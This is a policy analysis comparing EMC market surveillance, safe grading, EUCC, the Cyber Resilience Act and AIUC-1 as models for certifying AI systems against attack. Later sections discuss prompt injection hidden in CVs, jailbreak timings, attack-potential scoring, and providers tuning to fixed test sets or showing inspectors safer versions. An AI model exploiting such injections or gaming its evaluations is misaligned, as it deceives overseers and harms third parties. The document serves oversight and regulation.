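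The 1989 rule would suit AI better than either general self-declaration or a general duty to be audited. A provider could declare its own conformity if it had applied a standard that fixed the attack budget and the pass mark, and would otherwise need an outside report. The Commission can already extend the notified-body procedure from biometrics to other purposes in Annex III, after considering how well internal control works and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

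The main practical objection is that there may be too few notified bodies. With no standard for Article 15 in place, every provider under such a rule would need one at once, and the EU is still designating them. Queues could keep useful products off the market and favour large companies that can afford to wait. The Commission could limit the delays by starting with systems that read material from strangers and can harm people other than their owner, such as software that ranks job applicants from the documents they send in. The rule would also give industry a reason to help finish a standard with numerical requirements. Industry lacks that reason while most providers may declare conformity without a standard.

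## What inspections of self-declared products found

A manufacturer that declares its own product compliant has to show its evidence only if an authority requests it. National market surveillance authorities make such requests, and they also buy and test some products. Their joint campaigns provide the best public record of how often self-declared products meet the EMC Directive.

### How a campaign works

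The authorities coordinate in a working group called EMC ADCO, which chooses one kind of product for each campaign, often one it already suspects. According to EMC ADCO's *Report on the 5th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign*, the group chose laptop power supplies for 2012–13 because they had caused radio interference across Europe. EMC ADCO's *Report on the 13th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2021) describes a less targeted choice, in which six authorities compared electric tools, phone chargers and microwave ovens and narrowly preferred microwave ovens.

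Countries take part in the campaigns voluntarily and pay for the products and tests themselves. Fourteen joined the campaign on USB hubs, which give a computer extra sockets. EMC ADCO's *Report on the 14th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2022) recommended that each country pick five types, covering all prices and countries of origin. Authorities could buy from online marketplaces, and a shared database helped them avoid testing the same type twice. The 78 hubs cost between €1.82 and €189.99, and price had no visible connection with compliance.

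A laboratory then measures each product's emissions against the harmonised standard that the manufacturer named in its declaration, or against the current standard if there is no declaration. Inspectors also check the CE mark, the declaration and the manufacturer's name and address. Some ask for the technical documentation too.

The samples do not represent the European market, although EMC ADCO calls its sampling "quasi-random". The sampling favours suspect kinds of product, and each type within a kind counts once, however many units it sells. Even if the 78 hubs had been a random sample, their 47% pass rate would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 37% to 58%. The campaigns can show that breaches are common in the groups inspected, but not what share of all electrical goods breaks the rules.

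### The results

EMC ADCO's *Report on the Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign 2009/10* covers televisions, DVD players and Blu-ray players. Later EMC ADCO reports cover solar inverters, which feed power from solar panels into the mains (*Report on the 6th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign*, 2014); powerline adapters, which send data through a home's mains wiring (*Report on the 10th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign*, 2018); and LED lights (*Report on the 12th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign*, 2020).

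The table's emission and immunity figures are shares of the products tested. To be compliant overall, a product also had to pass the paperwork checks.

| Campaign | Products | Met emission limits | Met immunity requirements | Compliant overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment products, 2009–10 | 159 | 72% | 69% | 34% |
| Laptop power supplies, 2012–13 | 136 | 56% | not tested | 24% |
| Solar inverters, 2014 | 55 | 33% | not tested | 9% |
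| Powerline adapters, 2018 | 46 | 21% | not tested | 17% |
| LED lights, 2019–20 | 97 | 75% | 90% of 30 tested | 40% |
| Microwave ovens, 2020–21 | 62 | 79% | no results given | 61% |
| USB hubs, 2021–22 | 78 | 63% | no results given | 47% |

The overall figure for microwave ovens is uncertain, because the same report gives 68% in its breakdown by country of origin.

A campaign on household appliances followed in 2023, and the European Commission's *Report on the 15th joint cross-border EMC market surveillance campaign* (2024) covers it. The Czech Trade Inspection Authority's *CTIA inspected kitchen appliances* (2023) reports that inspectors in the Czech part of the campaign checked eight kitchen products and found no violations. If such products failed as often as the microwave ovens had, the chance of all eight passing would have been only 2%. The Czech sample was therefore probably better,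 or the checks less thorough, but eight products from one country are little evidence about the rest of the campaign.

The CE mark was almost no guide to performance. All but one of the 159 entertainment products carried it, yet only half of those assessed met both the emission and immunity requirements. Every powerline adapter carried a correct mark, but about four in five exceeded the emission limits.

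The 50% figure for entertainment products is somewhat too low. It represents 63 products out of 126, but only 112 had the full immunity tests. EMC ADCO apparently counted the other 14 as failures because they had already exceeded an emission limit, but left out products that met the emission limits and skipped the immunity tests. Of the 112, 63 (56%) passed both the emission and immunity tests.

Some products exceeded the limits by a wide margin. The worst DVD player put 26 dB too much noise on the mains, about twenty times the permitted voltage. EMC ADCO suspected that some makers had either ignored EMC when designing the product or left out the suppression components. Other products failed only administrative requirements. Leaving the maker's address off a hub, for example, doesn't cause radio interference, but it makes it harder to find the company responsible when a product does interfere.

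Repeat campaigns showed mixed progress. In 2011, 62% of LED lights met the emission limits and 17% were compliant overall. The 2019–20 results were clearly better, although fewer countries took part. For solar inverters, the European Commission reports no improvement in the second campaign, in 2019.

Inspectors can also find gaps in a standard. Some authorities measured emissions from microwave ovens between 2.4 and 2.5 GHz. Wi-Fi uses this band, and the ovens' standard sets no limit for it. At 3 metres, the average field was about 400 times the limit for neighbouring frequencies. EMC ADCO asked the standards bodies to consider setting a limit for the band.

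### Correct papers and quiet products

Of the USB hubs with a correct declaration, 84% met the emission limits, compared with 30% of those with a faulty declaration. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a large gap. The most likely explanation is that companies that are careful with engineering are also careful with paperwork. Correcting a declaration does not change a hub's emissions, so a rule requiring better paperwork would not necessarily reduce interference.

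The gap is also unusually large. This table shows how many products met the emission limits in each of six campaigns.

| Product | Correct declaration | Faulty declaration | No declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop power supplies | 40 of 60 | 13 of 32 | 13 of 29 |
| Solar inverters | 13 of 30 | 6 of 11 | 2 of 13 |
| Powerline adapters | 9 of 37 | 1 of 6 | none missing |
| LED lights | 48 of 62 | 11 of 13 | 14 of 22 |
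| Microwave ovens | 46 of 53 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| USB hubs | 37 of 44 | 6 of 20 | 5 of 13 |

Solar inverters and LED lights with faulty declarations exceeded the limits less often than those with correct ones, though the numbers were small. Missing declarations were a more consistent warning sign. In all five campaigns where some products lacked a declaration, those products exceeded the limits more often than products with correct ones. An authority with a small budget could reasonably ask for declarations first and test the products of companies that cannot supply one. It would also need to test products with correct declarations, because about a third of them (93 of 286) exceeded the limits.

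### Why immunity gets less checking

Only two of the seven campaigns in the results table produced immunity figures, and one of those tested fewer than a third of its products for immunity. EMC ADCO excluded immunity tests from the campaigns on laptop power supplies and solar inverters, and made them optional in every later campaign in the table. Nobody tested powerline adapters for immunity. EMC ADCO had run fifteen campaigns by 2023, so some outside the table may also have produced immunity figures.

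Of the 112 entertainment products tested for immunity, 35 failed. EMC ADCO found no statistically significant difference between the failure rates for immunity and emissions, so the results give no reason to think immunity needs less attention. Three of the 30 LED lights failed, but so few were tested that the true failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

Immunity tests are neglected partly because of their cost, since they take more equipment and judgement than emission tests. In 2009–10 the authorities did not test loudspeaker and headphone sockets, to save money, and they skipped some tests on some televisions, possibly because the specialist equipment was not available.

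Complaints probably matter too, because buyers are more likely to return a television that freezes than to report it. Authorities that act on complaints will therefore hear mostly about emissions. This bias would be worse for AI agents, whose failures can also harm people other than the buyer.

### What the Commission's evaluation could measure

The European Commission had consultants study the Directive between January 2020 and May 2021. They conducted 112 interviews (an annex counts 109) and received 458 responses to a survey of people who work with the Directive and 854 to a public consultation. They also analysed the market for 14 kinds of product and made case studies of five.

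Of the 299 survey respondents who answered the question, 44% called the Directive highly effective in reducing disturbance and 34% called it somewhat effective. In the public consultation, 40% thought it ineffective. Many of those replies came from radio amateurs, who complained that growing numbers of devices were drowning out weak signals, even when each device complied.

The consultants noticed that 210 replies, nearly all from Germany, closely followed a model answer on the website of an amateur radio club. Another 11, from Finland, were almost identical to one another. The Commission kept them all, since the senders had given their names and were entitled to their views, but analysed the groups separately.

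Neither group is neutral, since more than half of the survey's participants came from industry and radio amateurs want as little radio interference as possible. But amateurs also use sensitive receivers and are more likely than most people to notice interference. Consumer associations might have balanced these views, but those approached for interviews declined because they do not keep track of the Directive.

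Measurements could settle the disagreement, but the Commission acknowledges that nobody measures disturbance systematically outside the campaigns on selected products. Industry representatives pointed out that complaints do not seem to have risen despite the growth in equipment, but this is weak evidence because people find interference harder to recognise on digital services. The 78% figure therefore measures informed opinion, and the Directive's effect on disturbance remains unknown.

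The consultants also looked for the number of inspections in each country and the average time needed to remove a product from sale, but the evaluation records that it was "not possible to obtain data" on either. Respondents said that some countries relied too heavily on checking documents, and that products ordered online and arriving in small parcels were hard to intercept. The Commission concluded that people saw market surveillance as ineffective, but it treated enforcement as a matter for a separate law and still judged the Directive effective. That separation is hard to defend in a regime based on self-declaration, because a declaration provides little assurance if nobody is likely to check it.

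### Retesting a declared AI system

A company might sell software that ranks job applicants and declare that a named attack program, which hides instructions in CVs, succeeds in at most 1% of scenarios. An authority could begin its inspection by buying the product, as it does with a USB hub. EU law lets market surveillance authorities buy samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them use that power remotely. An undercover purchase matters because a provider could give a known inspector a safer version.

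The authority could then run the attack program on 300 new scenarios of the same kind. If the true breach rate were the declared 1%, seven or more breaches would occur only about 3% of the time, so seven would be strong evidence against the declaration. Seven or more would occur only about 40% of the time if the true rate were 2%, but nearly always if it were 5%. A retest of this size would therefore reliably detect only declarations that greatly understate the breach rate.

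An ordinary customer's account may be enough for this test, though the provider might notice thousands of attacks and close the account. The inspector should record the closure, because blocking attackers is part of the product's protection. The authority would then need the provider's cooperation to finish the test. It would also need inside access to simulate an attacker who knows how the filters work. For high-risk systems, the AI Act gives authorities full access to documentation and to training and test data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient.

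The inspectors need people who can run the attack program, adapt it to the product and decide what counts as a breach. They also need a precise description of the original test. EMC ADCO found that the standard for powerline adapters did not specify one emission test in enough detail, so different laboratories might get different results. An AI declaration that names neither the attack program nor its budget would have a much worse version of the same fault.

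Compliance can also depend on how the customer sets up the product. One plasma television met the emission limits only after its owner fitted a ferrite, a part that absorbs noise on a cable. EMC ADCO passed the television because the ferrite and instructions came in the box. An inspector could likewise accept an AI filter that the customer has to switch on, but a filter that is on by default would protect more people.

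An authority should run the declared attack program to check whether the provider reported its result honestly, and a newer, stronger program to check whether the product is still adequately protected.

### When the model changes after the test

An inspector who buys a refrigerator can expect it to be much the same as the one its maker tested, but a hosted AI model may change between tests. If the provider fixes a weakness after hearing from the authority, the inspector can no longer reproduce the failure. An update meant to improve how the model ranks job applicants could also accidentally weaken its protection against hostile CVs.

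EMC testing campaigns are too slow for software that is updated often. Authorities tested USB hubs from July 2021 to March 2022, and EMC ADCO published the results in November 2022. Software updated every month would have gone through about sixteen versions between the first test and the report.

The Act's trigger for a new assessment, a substantial modification, will miss many small updates. A regulator could deal with them by requiring the provider to:

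- give each combination of model, filters and standing instructions a version number, and record it in the logs;
- keep every declared version available to inspectors for a fixed period, as manufacturers keep technical documentation for ten years;
- rerun a fixed set of attacks before each update and keep the results.

Keeping an old version requires storage and, when an inspector uses it, computing time. The provider would not have to keep offering it to customers, which would be dangerous if it had a known weakness. Inspectors would still need new attacks, since developers may tune the product to the fixed set of attacks.

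Open-weight models are easier to retest because anyone can keep an exact copy of the file. An authority can test that copy years later without asking the developer.

### Who has the powers and the staff

National market surveillance authorities cannot enforce Article 15 against a job-ranking program until December 2027. The Act requires member states to give these authorities enough permanent staff who understand AI, data and cybersecurity, but it sets no number. It is hard to establish how many such people each country has hired, though a lack of readiness helped delay the high-risk rules, which is a bad sign.

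The Commission can already evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access to the model, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A national authority would normally supervise a job-ranking program built on another company's model.

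The UK AI Security Institute and private groups such as Gray Swan and FAR.AI have skilled attack testers but no authority over the EU market. The AI Office could hire outside experts of this kind, provided they do not also work for the developer under investigation.

National authorities will probably struggle to build this expertise separately. Nineteen countries joined the campaign on laptop power supplies, but only fourteen joined the one on solar inverters, and EMC ADCO attributed the drop to the complexity of the product and the measurements. Attack programs, unlike a radio receiver, also have to be replaced often. The AI Act provides for shared EU testing facilities to support national authorities. These facilities could maintain the attack programs and run the tests, while national authorities chose the products, bought them undercover and acted on the results.

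## Certification schemes designed for intelligent attackers

Laboratories were certifying products against human attackers long before language models came under attack. They test safes by cutting into them with power tools, and chip cards by trying to extract their secret keys. These certification schemes differ from the EMC Directive in how they express resistance, who does the testing, how long a result remains valid, and what happens when someone finds a new attack.

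### Safes

UL, an American testing organisation, rates safes by how many minutes they withstand an attack with particular tools. UL (2009) lists ten classes. One covers deposit safes, and the table shows the other nine. The number after the hyphen in a class's name is the length of the attack in minutes. According to Liberty Safe's *What do safe ratings mean*, a manufacturer's guide, "x6" means that testers may attack any of the six sides.

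| Attack with | Door or front only | Any side |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | TL-15, TL-30 | TL-15X6, TL-30X6 |
| Tools and torches | TRTL-30 | TRTL-15X6, TRTL-30X6, TRTL-60X6 |
| Tools, torches and explosives | – | TXTL-60X6 |

In tests for TL ratings, the clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe, according to the retailer Dean Safe's *Truth about TL ratings*. If a drill bit breaks, the testers stop the clock while they change it, so a burglar may need much longer than 15 minutes to break into a safe with a 15-minute rating.

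The European standard, EN 1143-1, also counts minutes but weights them by tool. CEN's *Secure storage units* (2017), the draft of the current edition, gives each tool a coefficient, which reflects how well the tool cuts and how much its noise or smoke would give the burglar away. Each tool also has a basic value for the difficulty of obtaining it, carrying it to the site and learning to use it. With a single tool, the safe's resistance is

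minutes of use × tool coefficient + basic value

in resistance units. If a cutter has a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 10 (invented figures), a safe that holds out for 8 minutes scores 50. Reaching 180 units against the same cutter would take 34 minutes.

Every safe has to reach two values, one for partial access, roughly a hole big enough to reach through, and one for complete access.

| Grade | Partial access (units) | Complete access (units) |
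|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| I | 30 | 50 |
| II | 50 | 80 |
| III | 80 | 120 |
| IV | 120 | 180 |
| V | 180 | 270 |
| VI | 270 | 400 |
| VII | 400 | 600 |
| VIII | 550 | 825 |
| IX | 700 | 1,050 |
| X | 900 | 1,350 |

Manufacturers cannot grade their own safes. Chubbsafes' *Test Procedures* explains that an accredited institute has to test them, and that insurers cover the contents for their full value only if the safe has the right grade. Insurance therefore gives buyers a reason to pay for a safe's resistance even if they cannot judge it themselves. Refrigerator buyers have no such reason to pay for immunity to electromagnetic interference.

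The measurement is less exact than the table suggests. CEN concedes that the results depend on the testing team's skill, and expects real burglaries to take considerably longer. The grades also become outdated. When the committee updated its list of attack tools for the first time since the first edition, it warned that safes tested to earlier editions can "usually be seen as less secure". EVS's *Secure storage units* (2019), the Estonian version of the new edition, took effect in May 2019. The standard has no clause on how long a grade lasts, so a safe tested in 2012 may keep a grade that it would not receive today.

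A regulator could apply the same weighting to AI. An attempt that the provider's monitoring would probably notice could count for more than one that looks like ordinary use. This weighting would partly answer Anthropic's objection that its automated attacker, unlike a real one, runs no risk of detection.

But a safe only has to hold until someone responds to the alarm. A burglar who has opened one safe also has to repeat most of the work on the next, whereas anyone can copy a published jailbreak in seconds.

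### Common Criteria and its European scheme

Chip cards have a similar problem with copying, because someone who works out how to extract a key from one card can publish the method. Many card makers have their products evaluated under Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products. *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, by Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, traces the standard to American Defense Department rules of the 1980s.

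The EU built its first cybersecurity certification scheme, EUCC, on this standard. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the rules, which have applied since 27 February 2025. Certification is voluntary, but companies may not assess their own products. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and a certification body reviews the results and issues the certificate.

The scheme has five levels of vulnerability analysis, called AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

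| Level | Product withstands attackers up to | EUCC assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic | Substantial |
| 3 | Enhanced-basic | High |
| 4 | Moderate | High |
| 5 | High | High |

Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluators' handbook, tells the evaluator to act as an attacker of the chosen strength. At the lowest level, this means searching public sources for known weaknesses. At level 5, the evaluator also works methodically through the design and source code. The evaluator must describe each test in enough detail for a colleague to repeat it and get an equivalent result.

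At level 4, the evaluator does not have to look for weaknesses that only an attacker of more than moderate strength could exploit. If the evaluator finds one anyway, they report it as "residual", and the product can still be certified. The certificate therefore covers resistance only to a stated attacker. prEN 18282, the draft standard for AI, seems to leave each provider to define that attacker.

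### Scoring an attack

Attack potential measures the effort that an attack takes. In the general method, the evaluator adds up points for five factors:

attack potential = time + expertise + knowledge of the product + window of opportunity + equipment

Malacario and colleagues list the score bands. An attack that scores below 10 needs only a basic attacker. Scores of 10 to 13 are enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate and 20 to 24 high. An attack that scores 25 or more is residual even at level 5.

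Smartcards have their own scale, set out in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA scores finding an attack separately from using it, and assumes that one person finds the attack and writes instructions that someone else then follows on another card.

| Factor | Points for finding | Points for using |
|---|---|---|
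| Time, from under an hour to over four months | 0–6 | 0–10 |
| Expertise, from layman to several kinds of expert | 0–7 | 0–6 |
| Knowledge, from public to closely guarded | 0–9 | 0–5 |
| Access, from under 10 samples to over 100 | 0–3 | 0–6 |
| Equipment, from none to several bespoke kinds | 0–7 | 0–8 |

A sixth factor covers special samples that make the evaluator's work easier. The evaluator adds the two columns. A card resists attackers with basic attack potential if the total is at least 16, enhanced-basic if it is at least 21, moderate if it is at least 25, and high if it is at least 31.

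*Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), a presentation to an industry body for secure chips, scores part of a published attack on the protected area of certain phone processors. The attack combines four weaknesses. Finding each one takes one expert up to a week or a month, with a single device and standard equipment. O'Donoghue rates this work at 6 to 8 points. On ENISA's scale, a week's work gets 2 points for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment, for a total of 8.

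The final rating depends heavily on how the evaluator combines the four weaknesses. ENISA scores the whole attack once. Suppose that finding all four weaknesses takes two months, which gives 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 points. If a layman with ordinary equipment can then repeat the attack within an hour, using it adds 2 points, and the total of 13 is too low for any rating. If repeating it takes a proficient person most of a day, using it adds 7 points, and the total of 18 falls in the basic band. But if the evaluator scored each weakness separately at 8 points, the total would be 32, enough for the top band even before adding points for using the attack. O'Donoghue complains that the method does not really consider attacks in several parts.

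AI systems would score low on this scale. An expert took seven hours to jailbreak the better defended of two systems that the UK AI Security Institute compared. That earns 1 point for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment. A layman who copies the jailbreak within an hour adds 2 points, for a total of 9. The other system took ten minutes to jailbreak and would score only one point less. An AI version of the scale would need much finer steps at the bottom, but it should still score finding an attack and using it separately.

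AI also changes the scores of ordinary products. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic for estimates of how long an attack takes. Suppose an attack scores 31 because finding it and using it each take an expert more than a month. If an AI agent lets a proficient person do each in under a week, its score falls by 12 points, and the unchanged product's resistance falls from high to basic.

### What a certificate leaves out

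Applicants can write their own security target, the document that states what the product protects and against what. An AI provider could therefore have its login system certified and leave out the model, although the European Commission requires the certificate or its report to state whether the certification covers the whole product or only parts of it. The remedy is a protection profile, a common set of requirements for one category of product, which an applicant can claim to meet. A profile for email assistants could require the laboratory to include the model, its filters and its permissions in its evaluation.

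The evaluator may also disregard a weakness that attackers can't exploit in the product's intended environment, such as one that requires physical access to a machine kept in a locked room. This is reasonable for a bank's server but would be hard to justify for an AI assistant that reads mail from strangers.

Levels 4 and 5 are mostly unavailable to AI systems. The Commission reserves them for smartcards and similar devices, hardware in secure boxes, and products covered by certain listed profiles. Any other product needs an exception from the national authority, which must approve the evaluation method. The restriction makes sense because a high rating means little unless laboratories share a method for testing it.

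Malacario and colleagues criticise the scheme as insiders. A certificate is valid for one version of a product in one configuration, and they call keeping it up to date "onerous" for everyone involved. They also endorse an older complaint that the analysis is too subjective. To make it less so, they tried to calculate attack potential automatically from CVSS, a widely used severity score for software flaws. They used 20 flaws, all scored by the same evaluator because different evaluators might have interpreted the factors differently. Their better formula gave the right level for 12 flaws, too low a level for four and too high a level for four, which is too inaccurate to replace the evaluator.

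Evaluation is also slow and expensive. ENISA expects about three person-months of testing for a new chip at level 5. At an assumed €15,000 per person-month, the testing costs €45,000, excluding documentation and the certification body's fee. That is three times the Commission's estimate for EMC testing. An evaluation can also go out of date before it ends. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) tells evaluators to repeat their search of the public vulnerability databases if the last search is at least 30 days old when they finish their report.

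O'Donoghue's main objection is that the smartcard method suits products that attackers physically hold and manufacturers rarely update. Connected devices get regular patches, and the most important attacks on them are remote. Both points apply even more to a hosted AI model than to a phone.

### When somebody finds a new attack

An EUCC certificate normally lasts at most five years, during which the holder has to watch for newly discovered weaknesses. When it learns of one that might affect the product, it has to analyse the consequences, if necessary by calculating the attack potential. If only an attacker stronger than the certificate covers could exploit the weakness, it counts as residual and the certificate stands. Otherwise, the holder has to propose a repair to the certification body. If no repair is possible, the certification body withdraws the certificate.

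The holder of a certificate promises to sell only products "strictly identical" to the certified one, which complicates repairs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) gives fixing an exploitable weakness as an example of a major change, which requires a new evaluation. Customers who had to wait for that evaluation would keep using a product with a known weakness. The 2024 rules therefore let a holder with an approved patching procedure release a fix for a critical weakness immediately, if it sends the fix to the laboratory within five working days. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would need a similar procedure.

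The scheme also allows a product that has not changed to be reassessed when attackers have improved. The laboratory can repeat the relevant parts of its vulnerability analysis, and the certification body then confirms, extends or withdraws the certificate. The AI Act's "substantial modification" trigger does not cover this kind of reassessment. Reassessment under the scheme is not automatic, but the holder can ask for it, or the certification body can decide that it has good reason to review the certificate.

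National authorities have to check at least 4% of certificates each year, while the EMC campaigns have no such quota. The authorities choose certificates by risk, so a doubtful product should be more likely to be checked than under random selection, which would give each certificate about an 18% chance of a check over five years.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

EUCC is voluntary, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 is mandatory for most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Its Annex I includes two duties similar to those in the EMC Directive. A product must keep its essential functions available, including under attacks that flood it with traffic. It must also minimise any harm it does to the availability of services that other devices and networks provide.

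The Act needs both because criminals can take over thousands of security cameras and use them to overwhelm a website. The cameras' owners may notice nothing, just as the owner of a drill that causes radio interference may not hear it on the neighbour's radio.

The duty to others is narrower than an AI emission limit would have to be, because it concerns only availability. It covers an agent that floods a stranger's server with requests but not one that writes instructions for a crime. The Act also has no counterpart to the compatibility level. It leaves to standards how much traffic a product may send and how much it has to withstand.

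Manufacturers may assess most products themselves. The Act is stricter about "important" products, which it divides into two classes. The lower class includes password managers, routers and general-purpose virtual assistants for the home. Manufacturers may assess these themselves only if they apply harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable European certification scheme. Otherwise they need an outside body. This is close to the 1989 EMC rule. The higher class, which includes firewalls, always needs outside assessment or certification. For a few "critical" products, including smartcards, the Commission can make a European certificate compulsory.

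The Act differs most from the EMC Directive in what it requires after sale. The manufacturer must deal with weaknesses throughout a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. It must provide security updates without delay, generally free of charge. If it learns that attackers are exploiting a weakness, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

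The Act as adopted sets these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | Entry into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on designating outside assessment bodies |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited weaknesses and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Everything else, including the security requirements |

The last date comes nine days after the AI Act's requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III start to apply. If a high-risk AI system is also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that Act's security requirements, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity demonstrates this. The provider still has to meet the article's accuracy and robustness requirements. It normally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure, but it cannot use self-assessment under that procedure to avoid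 the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter rules for important and critical products.

Because of this link, the company that sells job-ranking software must make it secure when sold and repair it afterwards. The link does less for services that people use only through a website, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers remote processing that a product needs to work, such as the servers behind an email app, but not every online service. A chatbot with no app may fall outside the Act.

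### Schemes for AI

ETSI EN 304 223 is a European standard for the baseline security of AI models and systems that grew out of a British government code of practice. Its thirteen principles cover a system from design to retirement. Developers have to test what they release, and the standard recommends independent testers with relevant skills. It sets no common attack budget or maximum success rate for attacks, so two companies could follow it and have very different results under attack. It is also not among the standards the Commission requested from CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

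AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for such agents, launched it in 2025. By the company's account, outside auditors check a provider's safeguards, and testers attack the agent with jailbreaks, prompt injections and other hostile inputs. The certificate lasts a year, but the provider must repeat the technical tests at least every three months, and the company revises the standard just as often.

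That timetable fits the pace of attacks far better than five years does. The link to insurance could also help, as it does for safes, because an insurer that pays for breaches has a reason to refuse weak products. But the company behind AIUC-1 also gains customers when more agents qualify, whereas safe insurers rely on grades from a separate testing institute. How well this works will depend on who bears the losses.

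No public study seems to show that agents certified under either standard resist attack better than others. Comparing certified and uncertified agents would not show whether certification improves resistance, because careful companies are probably the first to seek certificates. A better study would run the same attack program, with the same budget, against each agent before its provider began preparing for certification and again afterwards. It would also have to test similar agents whose providers did not seek a certificate over the same period, since most developers improve their defences anyway.

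### An attack budget, an expiry date and a duty to repair

The table sets these schemes beside the EMC Directive. The entries for AIUC-1 follow the company's own account.

| Scheme | Unit of resistance | Who tests | How long the result holds | After a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMC Directive | Volts, volts per metre | Usually the manufacturer | No expiry date | No duty to improve units that complied when sold |
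| Safes, EN 1143-1 | Minutes weighted by tool | Accredited institute | No expiry date | Committee can update the tool list |
| EUCC | Attack potential | Accredited laboratory | Normally up to five years | Holder repairs the product or loses the certificate |
| Cyber Resilience Act | None | Usually the manufacturer | No expiry date | Manufacturer repairs during the support period |
| AIUC-1 | No common unit | Outside auditors and testers | One year, with quarterly tests | Company revises the standard |

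EMC testing does not need an attack budget because a field of 3 volts per metre is the same whoever produces it. AI certification would have to measure attacks by budget instead of field strength. Certification schemes for safes and smartcards show that a committee can combine time, skill and tools into one usable number, though this takes some judgement. An AI certificate should give separate scores for finding an attack and for using it, and a regulator should give more weight to the score for using it where the same message works against every customer.

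An AI certificate also needs an expiry date, because attackers keep improving. Five years would be far too long, but any fixed period is a guess. It would be better for a certificate to lapse after a year, or within a few weeks of the standards body adopting a stronger attack program, whichever comes first. The provider would then rerun the attacks without repeating the whole evaluation. Small companies would still find this expensive, so the shared EU testing facilities might have to run the program for them.

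For hosted models, a duty to repair could follow the EUCC rule on critical patches: the provider releases the fix first and the laboratory checks it afterwards. The check is necessary because a filter tuned to stop one reported message may let through a slightly different one, or start to block legitimate requests.

If the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix a serious weakness, the certification body can withdraw the certificate, as it would for a chip with a flaw in its circuits. Withdrawal would warn companies about to build on the model, but it would not affect copies already in use.
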